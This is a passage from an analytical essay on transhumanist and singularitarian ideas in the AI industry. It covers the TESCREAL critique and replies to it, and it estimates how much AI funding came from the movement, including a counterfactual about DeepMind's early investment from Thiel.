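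Amodei also rejects an instant singularity, because research needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws and habits slow new treatments. A clever system can find ways around some of these limits but can't remove them all at once. This argument resembles Max More's old objection to Kurzweil. It also makes Amodei's forecasts easier to criticise in detail, because he names the bottlenecks he thinks AI could overcome.

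Kurzweil assumed that the rate of overall progress doubles every ten years, which would bring it to ten times its 2000 level in 2033 and 120 times in 2069. Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology, starting whenever powerful AI arrives. Altman's decade of research in a year is also a tenfold speed-up, and a decade in a month is 120-fold. The tenfold forecasts therefore roughly agree with Kurzweil about the 2030s, but he measured progress differently and expected a smooth rise, while Amodei and Altman expect AI to cause a jump.

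Amodei's views on the body are close to Kurzweil's. Besides a doubled lifespan, he raised the possibility that people who reached 150 would survive until medicine could let them live as long as they liked. This idea is usually called longevity escape velocity, and he gave no date for it. He says much less about merging with machines. He avoided uploaded minds and space travel because he thinks a "sci-fi" tone makes people take the subject less seriously, and he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

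Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman differ most on how much depends on what people do. Kurzweil thinks the Singularity will come almost regardless of anyone's choices. Amodei describes what the world could look like if everything goes right, and has often warned about what could go wrong. Altman is somewhere in between, because he writes as though abundance is coming but makes it depend on solving a problem nobody has solved.

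### Superintelligence as an investment

OpenAI's first terms for investors, which Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, were unusually frank about what a share in superintelligence might be worth. In a purple box at the top, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and said it would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

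Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, was unmoved and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought OpenAI would struggle to present it as a noble cause when investors would care about their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The warning and the cap therefore rested on the same grand prediction, treated as a risk in the first case and an opportunity in the second. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to PBS News (2026), and the 2025 restructuring had replaced the capped structure.

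Anthropic used a more conventional argument when it sought billions of dollars in 2023. In a pitch to investors that soon leaked, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is close to Thiel's advice at the 2007 Singularity Summit to bet on a single winner. The argument also gives investors a reason to hurry, which is in some tension with Anthropic's worries about a race. The prediction looks wrong so far, because several developers still have models of similar ability.

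Musk's language is the most expansive. When SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, he announced that the combined business would work towards "a sentient sun" and carry consciousness to the stars. This closely resembles the last of Kurzweil's six epochs, in which intelligence saturates the universe. The announcement was also a sales pitch, made while SpaceX was preparing to go public. In it, Musk also estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, because solar power is plentiful there.

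Only the second claim is useful to an investor. It depends on launch costs, the weight of solar panels, how fast a satellite can get rid of heat and how long chips survive radiation, and anyone will be able to check it by early 2029. No result over the next few years could count against the idea of a sentient sun, yet that idea makes the possible gain look so large that even a tiny chance of success seems worth funding. Karnofsky objected to the same reasoning when the Singularity Institute was asking for donations.

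## The charge that a shared ideology steers AI

Altman and Amodei promise a future much like Kurzweil's, and some of their companies' first backers had also supported the Singularity Institute. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think a shared ideology explains both facts. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and Torres is a philosopher who spent about a decade in the movement before turning against it. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, and those ideologies to eugenics. They call the seven TESCREAL, an acronym that lists them in roughly the order they appeared.

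| Ideology | Central belief | People linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, best of all in free markets | Max More, Tom Bell |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will bring about a radically better world | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
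| Cosmism | Our descendants should leave biology behind and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill |

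### From Galton to AGI

Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres start with two waves of eugenics. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave. They argue that the other six TESCREAL ideologies are closely tied to it, and that people who held them founded and funded the companies now trying to build AGI. They conclude that the ideologies drive the race to build it, though they accept that many people who work on AGI don't share them.

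The history is fairly well documented. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after he named transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the paper, quotes Huxley's hope that controlling heredity would let the species transcend itself. The movements also share people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropian mailing list before Bostrom helped found longtermism and Yudkowsky started LessWrong.

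Gebru and Torres also present evidence that racist and elitist attitudes survived. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropian list a message claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message, but left open whether genes play any part in differences between groups. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described an internal scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ below 120. These examples matter because they come from influential people and organisations, but they can't show how common such views are among everyone the acronym covers.

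### What an origin can prove

A view's ancestry doesn't make it false or harmful. Galton also developed correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and researchers now use these statistical methods to detect racial bias in AI. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and his support for eugenics doesn't discredit wildlife conservation. The link to eugenics counts against transhumanism only if transhumanism still contains what was wrong with eugenics.

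Coercion was the worst part of eugenics. California sterilised about 20,000 people under laws that lasted from 1909 to 1979. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, replies in *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism* (2022) that most transhumanists emphasise consent, and that its absence is the main problem with what people usually mean by eugenics. That is a good reply about coercion, but eugenicists also ranked people by their supposed worth, which doesn't require force. Galton himself hoped to breed a gifted race through "judicious marriages". Bostrom once listed less intellectual people having more children than intellectual ones as a possible threat to humanity's future. Someone can hold that view and oppose every form of compulsion. But people can also want a cure for deafness, or a better memory, without thinking that deaf or forgetful people are worth less.

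The link between eugenics and AGI is weaker. Gebru and Torres point to the importance that eugenicists and proponents of AGI both attach to intelligence, and there is at least one direct connection. In 2023 Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement defending mainstream research on IQ. The statement was published during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book that argued genes probably contribute to racial gaps in test scores. The researchers later removed the reference. But the definition is about reasoning, planning and learning from experience and has nothing to do with race, and GPT-4 would have had the same abilities under any other definition.

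AI researchers also had this goal before transhumanism had its modern name. Turing was writing about thinking machines in 1950, and the founders of the field proposed their first workshop in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay. Gebru and Torres can answer that most researchers had given up such ambitions by the 1990s and that transhumanists revived them. This is largely right. The first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited, appeared in 2007, when the subject was close to taboo. The ideologies therefore help explain who pursued the goal when it was unfashionable, but they explain much less about why the largest technology companies adopted it once it looked profitable.

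### Common members and common beliefs

One can accept that these communities overlap and still doubt that they share a doctrine. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres and Sirius (2023) discuss whether many people accept all seven ideologies. Torres's definition doesn't require this. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a TESCREAList, and compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown together until nobody can see where one ends.

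There are 120 ways to hold at least two of seven beliefs, and two people can both qualify without sharing any. An Extropian cosmist who wants free markets and uploaded minds would count, and so would an effective altruist who is active on LessWrong and donates to malaria charities. Real people's beliefs overlap more than this, since many of them favor some form of transhumanism, but their views can still differ widely.

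In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that the label lumps different views together and treats thought experiments as plans. Torres, for example, cites Yudkowsky's claim that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an enormous number of people each get an eyelash in their eye. This is a puzzle about whether tiny harms add up, and Yudkowsky wasn't recommending torture. Brennan's objection doesn't cover everything Torres quotes, because Yudkowsky was proposing a policy when he called for military strikes on data centres that break a ban on advanced AI.

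Transhumanists disagree about both their goals and AI. Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, contrasts David Pearce, who wants to engineer paradise, with Max More, who rejects utopia. In 2023 More wrote as though people had to choose between stopping advanced AI out of fear and pursuing its benefits as fast as possible. David Wood, a British transhumanist, answered in *The rise of AI* (2023) that this was a false choice. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, Wood also argues that critics hear one person defend an idea and assume that everyone who uses the same label agrees. In his experience, longtermist arguments persuade only a few intellectuals and don't guide the daily decisions of people who build technology.

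The acronym also fits James Hughes poorly. He and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh discussed its faults on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes, a sociologist, ran the World Transhumanist Association and co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom. Few people are more central to the movement, but he is on the political left. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone. *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding* contrasts this "democratic transhumanism" with the libertarian kind, whose followers treat the future as already determined. Hughes rejects More's early politics, and by denying that history is heading towards a fixed goal he also rejects an important part of Kurzweil's thesis.

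Torres's best answer is that people like Hughes don't run AI companies. Torres accepts that not everyone in the bundle holds its most radical views, but says the most influential people often do. That is reasonable about Musk, Thiel and a few others, but it is narrower than the original claim. It concerns the beliefs of some powerful people, who could hold them without sharing a doctrine with thousands of others.

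Funding is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI and whose director advised xAI. Counting a grant like this as support for the race assumes what Gebru and Torres are trying to prove.

Torres also acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, but calls the ideologies "no less integral". Yet some companies with no known ties to the movement also pursue AGI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, named AGI as its main AI goal, and DeepSeek has pursued it since its founding. They may have got the goal from OpenAI and DeepMind. If so, the ideologies could have helped to start a race that competition now keeps going, and that would continue even if every transhumanist changed their mind.

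### The people who want AI stopped

Some of the best-known followers of these ideologies want to ban AGI, which is odd if the ideologies drive people to build it. Torres answers that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, hope for much the same future. They disagree about whether AI built now would kill everyone before that future arrives. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's similar conclusion that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions.

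There is good evidence for this in Yudkowsky's case. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough had to survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". But a vision of the far future that leads one person to build AGI and another to campaign against it can't by itself explain the race to build it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether anyone can control such a machine, which is a question about AI rather than transhumanism.

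*Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts Gebru and Torres's argument, makes the stronger claim that the threat of apocalypse motivates members of the bundle to build AGI first, despite temporary calls to stop. This describes OpenAI's founders well, since they wanted to build it before Google did. It also fits Musk, who signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in 2023 and founded xAI within months. It doesn't fit MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban and has no product to sell. Some opponents of superintelligence also come from outside the bundle. The Future of Life Institute, which has close ties to the bundle, organised a call for a ban in October 2025, and the signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

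Gebru and Torres's practical objection to AGI still stands, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising papers, solving maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Testers now routinely check general models for particular dangers, but nobody can list everything people will use them for.

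Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems instead. These are easier to test but not necessarily safer. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company took their program for designing medicines, which had a clear scope, and told it to look for toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In six hours it produced 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

### What counts as extinction

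Torres's later work concerns a different disagreement. In an interview published by Jacobin (2025), Torres attributes "human extinctionist preferences" to many Silicon Valley leaders because they welcome a future in which digital beings replace biological humans. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from "final" extinction, in which it disappears without leaving any successors. If intelligent machines took over and the last humans died out, that would be terminal but not final extinction.

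This distinction is useful because people can say they want to prevent human extinction and mean only the final kind. Larry Page's side of his quarrel with Musk, as Musk and Tegmark tell it, shows why the difference matters. Kurzweil is harder to place because he thinks people who merge with machines will still be human, so by his own account humanity does not go extinct. Torres would probably say Kurzweil has only changed the meaning of "human".

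The astronomer Milan Ćirković, a transhumanist, rejects the whole accusation in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of a book by the critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch compares transhumanists with radical environmentalists who would welcome a world without people. Ćirković replies that most living transhumanists don't consider human extinction necessary or desirable. He adds that new forms of life don't have to wipe out old ones, since bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved and birds diversified alongside mammals.

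Ćirković's examples are true but selective. Bacteria are an enormous group, and a group can survive while most of its species vanish. The closest precedent for a cleverer kind of human meeting an older kind is the arrival of modern humans in Europe, after which the Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years. Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who calls AIs our descendants and says natural selection works against favouring one's own generation over later ones. AIs carry none of our genes, so natural selection gives people no reason to step aside for them, and people wouldn't have to step aside even if it did.

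### A religion for atheists?

Torres calls the bundle "a 'religion' for atheists", in which people build heaven themselves, cryonics offers resurrection, and AGI is the god, or the demon if something goes wrong. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a world divided between good and evil. They expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in glorified bodies. Geraci found much the same pattern in the popular books of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. In their books, the limits of the body take the place of evil, machines or virtual worlds supply the new bodies, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees the outcome.

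Kurzweil makes the comparison with religion easy. In his 2005 book he writes that the universe's ultimate destiny is for its "dumb" matter to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Asked whether God exists, he has answered "Not yet". His forecast still differs from a traditional apocalypse, because no god intervenes, nobody judges the dead, and engineers do the work over several decades. Cannon also says that transhumanism has no position on sin or redemption, so Christians can accept it without swapping one religion for another.

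Kurzweil acknowledges the likeness but denies that it explains his views. He says in the same book that he wasn't looking for a substitute for religion, but came to the subject by studying trends to time his inventions. His career supports this account, and his charts of computing costs use real data, even if one disputes the law he draws from them. His reply defends his forecasts for the next few decades much better than it defends his sixth epoch, because no chart shows that the universe has a destiny.

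A resemblance to religion can't make a forecast false. The Book of Isaiah promises that the ears of the deaf will be opened, and cochlear implants now do something close to that for many people. The resemblance matters only as a reason to suspect wishful thinking, which can be tested. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that several of her male colleagues expected mind uploading to arrive just in time to save them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a large collection of AI forecasts and didn't find it. Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI, and AI has come much closer to meeting it, while his date for longevity escape velocity has slipped badly. Wishful thinking is therefore a more plausible explanation for his views on ageing than on AI.

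### Becker and the alchemists

The most prominent recent critic is Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he attacks what he calls the ideology of technological salvation, which he finds in Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, effective altruism and the space plans of Musk and Jeff Bezos. Becker thinks its followers treat every problem as one that technology can solve, which suits an industry that needs to keep growing. The ideology also promises them an escape from all limits, including death. He argues that many of these plans fail on scientific grounds, regardless of their politics.

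Endless growth is the clearest example. If the world's energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would rise roughly tenfold every century, and in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Moving into space would only postpone the limit. This is a strong objection to endless growth, but it has little bearing on whether machines will match people by 2029, and Kurzweil already accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit.

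The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, connects Becker's subject to Renaissance alchemy. He compares believers in AGI with the alchemists, who promised wealth and endless youth and won the support of kings. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on the search for the philosopher's stone. The age of a dream does not prove it false, since people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone managed it. But Farrell's comparison is a good warning that rich patrons who badly want to live forever are poor judges of people who promise to make it possible.

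Ćirković dismisses Becker's book as a hostile and ideological pamphlet. He mainly argues that nobody can have any future without managing the risks of extinction, so attacking the people who study those risks makes no sense. But Becker disputes the claim that AI is the most urgent of these risks, and a person can reject that claim while worrying a great deal about nuclear war. Ćirković's argument would be a good reply to someone who thought extinction didn't matter.

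### Who gains from inevitability

Kurzweil and Altman have described AI development as practically unstoppable. Critics think such claims are convenient for people who sell AI, because if AI will come whatever anyone does, then regulation is pointless, investors must act quickly, and no company is to blame for building it.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that the language of AI executives combines two ideas. The first is that technology is an unstoppable force and the main cause of social change. The second is that this change is good, and that technical solutions are better than any other kind. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an unstoppable change could easily be bad. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, thinks speculation about AI flourishes partly because its basic concepts are so vague, and partly because people see a chance to profit from the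 turmoil.

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it wrong, and some history supports Kurzweil's claim of inevitability. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Other limits have held much better. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person since. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, colleagues around the world condemned him and a court sent him to prison for three years. That restraint may not last. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Altman was among the backers of Preventive, a start-up that aims to edit embryos to prevent hereditary disease. Its success would be weak evidence of inevitability, because it would depend on investors paying to overcome a limit that most scientists had accepted.

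AI companies also have trouble using the argument consistently. If AGI would arrive at the same time whoever built it, a company couldn't claim to bring its benefits sooner, only to build it more safely or keep it out of worse hands. If the company's work speeds up AGI's arrival, then the timing isn't inevitable, and the company shares responsibility for the results.

### The case for enhancement

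Even if the critics are right about the movement's history and motives, much of the moral case for transhumanism still holds. More than 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day, many of them after years of pain, weakness or dementia. If an infectious disease did this, hardly anyone would call the search for a cure eugenics or religion.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a useful test for people who object to enhancement. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some human ability should say whether it would be good to reduce it. If neither change would be good, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Few people who fear that much longer lives would be boring or unfair want to shorten healthy lives to 60. The test puts some of the burden of proof on those who want to keep things as they are. It doesn't prove that longer lives would be better, since people have built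 pensions, careers and families around the present length.

A person with ALS who wants to speak again has a claim to help that doesn't depend on any theory about posthumans. But some deaf people regard deafness as part of their culture rather than a defect, and many disabled people suffer more from inaccessible buildings and employers' prejudices than from their own bodies. A voluntary approach can respect both people who want their bodies changed and people who don't, provided that nobody has to accept enhancement to get help.

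An embryo can't consent, so its parents must choose for it, as parents already choose a child's school and diet. Adults can consent, but they may feel forced to take a drug because their competitors do. The pressure is worst where an advantage depends on other people not having it. For example, nobody would see better at a concert if everybody grew ten centimetres taller. A healthier heart, however, benefits its owner even if everyone else has one too.

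The remaining objection is that only the rich would benefit. *Whose Safety?* argues that the "humanity" in these utopias doesn't really include Black and marginalised people. Kurzweil usually answers that new technologies are expensive and bad at first but become cheap and good, as mobile phones did. But low prices may not be enough. Glasses have existed for more than 700 years and can cost a few dollars, yet the World Health Organization estimates that over 800 million people still lack the reading glasses they need. Hughes's answer, that governments should make sure people get enhancements, is therefore more convincing than Kurzweil's.

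## How much of AI's money came from the movement

Gebru and Torres argue that a shared ideology drives the race to build AGI. On most definitions, its followers paid for less than 1% of that race, though one very rich believer in the singularity could change the answer. If the ideology does drive the race, one might expect them to have paid for a large part of it.

The table compares the five organisations with the closest links to the movement. The percentages are shares of each organisation's total. "Avowed believers" are people and firms that publicly held transhumanist or singularity beliefs when they paid. The only ones here are Peter Thiel and his firm Founders Fund. The "doubtful" column covers four people. Elon Musk and Sam Altman share some transhumanist aims, Jaan Tallinn expects an intelligence explosion but mostly fears it, and Vitalik Buterin had paid for research on ageing before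 he made his largest gift to MIRI.

| Organisation | First large outside money | Avowed believers | Doubtful | Effective altruists | First large commercial backer | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Thiel, 2005–06 | 4% | 14% | 39% | none | at least $36 million |
| Singularity University | Google and others, 2008–09 | unknown | unknown | none known | Google | at least $32 million |
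| DeepMind | Thiel, 2011 | 22–67% | a few per cent | none known | Horizons Ventures, 2013 | about $52 million before its sale |
| OpenAI | Musk and others, 2016 | none known | 0.02% | 0.02% | Microsoft, 2019 | at least $185 billion |
| Anthropic | Tallinn, 2021 | none known | under 0.05% | about 0.2% | Google, around the end of 2022 | about $259 billion |

MIRI's total covers only its largest announced gifts, and an anonymous donor gave 43% of it. DeepMind's range is wide because nobody has published how much of the second round came from Thiel's side.

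OpenAI's funding comes to $185 billion, leaving out several smaller investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. That round grew to about $122 billion, and SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in all, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). A further round had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The total also includes Microsoft's $13 billion and SoftBank's earlier investments.

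Mowshowitz (2026), citing the company's securities filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public in November. The public offering raised another $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it.

The proportions were very different early on. Musk and Altman gave 31% of the $133.2 million that OpenAI's charity received, and Open Philanthropy gave 23%. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 71% of Anthropic's first two rounds. Nobody has traced about $60 million of OpenAI's gifts to a named donor. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists Fidelity Charitable, which passes on money for clients who can stay anonymous, among the main donors of 2018. TechStory reports that YC Research, one of the backers OpenAI named at its launch, never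 gave anything. If all the untraced money came from committed transhumanists, their share would be 45% of the gifts but only 0.03% of everything OpenAI has raised.

### Who counts as a believer

The five organisations together have raised about $444 billion. Each row below adds a group to the rows above it and uses the highest plausible figure.

| Who counts | Sum | Share of the $444 billion |
|---|---|---|
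| Thiel and Founders Fund | up to $37 million | under 0.01% |
| Musk, Altman, Tallinn and Buterin as well | up to $210 million | 0.05% |
| Effective altruists as well | up to $830 million | 0.2% |
| SoftBank as well | about $65 billion | 15% |

SoftBank belongs in the last row because of its founder, Masayoshi Son. At a trade fair in Barcelona in 2017, he predicted that the singularity would come within about thirty years, close to Kurzweil's date, and said this was why he was in such a hurry to raise and invest money. He has since said that SoftBank's purpose is to bring about superintelligence. If movement money means money from anyone who publicly believes in the singularity, Son is by far its largest source.

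It's reasonable to leave Son out when counting what the organised movement paid for. He made his fortune in software, telephones and internet companies, and he put money into OpenAI only after ChatGPT had made it famous. Amazon and Nvidia invested $80 billion in the same round without any such creed, so somebody else would probably have bought much of SoftBank's share. But his case shows that belief in a singularity can lead an investor to commit very large sums once the technology works.

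Musk's funding presents a similar difficulty. Anyone who counts his gifts to OpenAI should also count his own AI company, xAI, in which his rocket company SpaceX reportedly invested $2 billion in 2025. That investment is more than twice the total of the first three rows.

Money is also a poor measure of control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon now owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but they still have no vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

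### Who paid for deep learning

Public money paid for much of the early work on neural networks. The US Navy funded the perceptron, a simple learning machine, in the 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known, with support from the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation. Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and developers still train language models this way.

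By the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, started a programme under Hinton that brought together the few who were still interested. Its budget was probably a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so even its total over several years was probably less than Thiel put into DeepMind's first round.

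The programme's members soon had results. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a photo-labelling competition with a network now called AlexNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. They trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which sold for around $500 each. The years of salaries and grants behind the work cost far more, and Canadian taxpayers paid much of that.

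Governments also funded AI on a larger scale. The Pentagon's research agency spent roughly $150 million in the 2000s on CALO, a project to build an assistant that learns. That is about four times the highest estimate of what Thiel's side put into MIRI and DeepMind. Apple's Siri grew out of CALO.

After AlexNet, companies took over the funding of AI. Google already had a deep-learning group and bought Hinton's start-up. Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who is dismissive of talk of a singularity. Both firms wanted better search, advertising and photo tagging, and could pay for the research out of profits.

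AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* puts private investment in AI at $211 billion in 2025 and about $488 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of 2026, AI companies took about three-quarters of all venture funding, which totalled a record $510 billion (Riley 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Not all of that was for AI, and it partly overlaps with the private investment, because start-ups spend much of their investors' money on renting data centres.

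At this year's pace, the two streams together total about $3.6 billion a day. The $830 million that believers, doubtful cases and effective altruists gave over twenty years equals about five and a half hours at that rate.

### What a small sum could buy

A small sum can matter a great deal if nobody else will pay. DeepMind is the best example. Tremendous (2026), an angel investor's blog, quotes Hassabis as saying that "finding initial funding for this was very hard", and defends the investors who turned him down. According to Business Insider, Hassabis told *The New York Times* that he had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, which suggests that he had few other offers.

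The argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid Hoffman covered OpenAI's salaries when Musk stopped paying, so Musk's money was replaceable. Anthropic's founders had led some of the best-known work on language models, and by 2021 they could surely have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on worse terms. Looking only at successes also overstates what early donors achieved. MIRI depended on such donors for longer than any of the others and never built the AI it was founded to build. Founders Fund also backed Vicarious, another company founded in 2010 to build human-level AI. Vicarious attracted Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz as well, but it never came close to matching DeepMind, and in 2022 Google's parent company bought it for its robotics.

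The movement's introductions may have been worth as much as its money. Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit, which cost Thiel and the other sponsors very little. But Thiel's business friends mattered too. LittleSis lists five early owners of DeepMind, and three of them (Thiel, Musk and the investor Scott Banister) had been involved with PayPal. Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures came from neither the movement nor PayPal.

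The evidence on recruiting is thinner, because nobody seems to have surveyed the early staff about why they joined. The strongest evidence that the movement helped is Sutskever, who left Google for OpenAI in 2015 and later said he had turned down offers worth several times as much. Musk's name helped, and Altman had asked him to be at least publicly supportive for that reason. But OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and it attracted researchers by promising to share its discoveries and keep AI safe, without mentioning living forever. Sutskever had also trained in Hinton's publicly funded laboratory, and the eight Google researchers who invented the transformer did so without a mission like OpenAI's.

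The movement's effect on the respectability of AGI as a goal is the hardest to measure. Goertzel and Legg gave the subject its present name, and the Summits gave people somewhere to discuss it when most academics would not. The leading AI companies now talk openly about it. But AGI's keenest supporters also promised immortality, which might have made AGI harder for a young researcher in 2008 to take seriously.

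Working machines probably did much more than the movement's arguments to change scientists' minds. Hinton said in 2023 that he had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, until he saw what the latest language models could do. The movement's arguments had been available to him for decades. They seem to have had more effect on company founders, such as Legg, who read Kurzweil, and Altman, who read Bostrom.

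### DeepMind without Thiel

If Thiel had declined to invest in DeepMind in 2010, its founders might have turned to other backers. Tallinn had a fortune from Skype and was already giving money to the Singularity Institute, but he did not invest in DeepMind until a year later. Horizons Ventures had shown it was willing to fund AI by backing Siri in 2009, but Siri had a product to show. Larry Page was also interested in AI, but he might have hired the founders instead of funding them.

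Hassabis and Legg could also have stayed in research at University College London's Gatsby unit, which Hinton had set up in 1998 with money from a British charitable foundation. That would have paid their own salaries, but not those of the fifty or so researchers DeepMind had by 2013. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had started a brain-inspired AI company, Numenta, in 2005 largely with his own fortune, but Hassabis wasn't rich enough to do the same.

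In a plausible bad case, therefore, DeepMind would have started about two years later, in early 2013, after AlexNet led investors to look for people who understood neural networks. It would have had little to sell to Google in January 2014. Google would still have had Hinton and its own laboratory, and might have hired Hassabis and Legg directly.

Without DeepMind, OpenAI's founders would still have had a reason to start a rival to Google, because they were responding to the company as a whole. But Musk's reason would have been weaker without his experience as a DeepMind shareholder. Without his promise of up to $1 billion and his help in recruiting, OpenAI would have been smaller or started later. DeepMind also affected how OpenAI developed. In an email quoted by The Verge, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind". His departure made OpenAI's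 search for a large commercial partner more urgent, although the cost of computing would have forced that search eventually.

Language models would have existed without OpenAI. Google already had the transformer and announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. It held back a wide public release until ChatGPT succeeded, so OpenAI probably sped up the commercial race more than the underlying science.

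Suppose, as a rough guess, that there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would have found no other backer for two years, that 50% of any delay would have carried over to OpenAI, and that 50% of OpenAI's delay would have carried over to the field. The expected delay to the field is then 0.5 × 2 years × 0.5 × 0.5, or three months. If all three percentages are 80% instead, it is about a year. Either delay is a very large effect for £1.4 million, but neither is evidence that AGI would have stayed a fringe idea without Thiel.

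### China's AI companies

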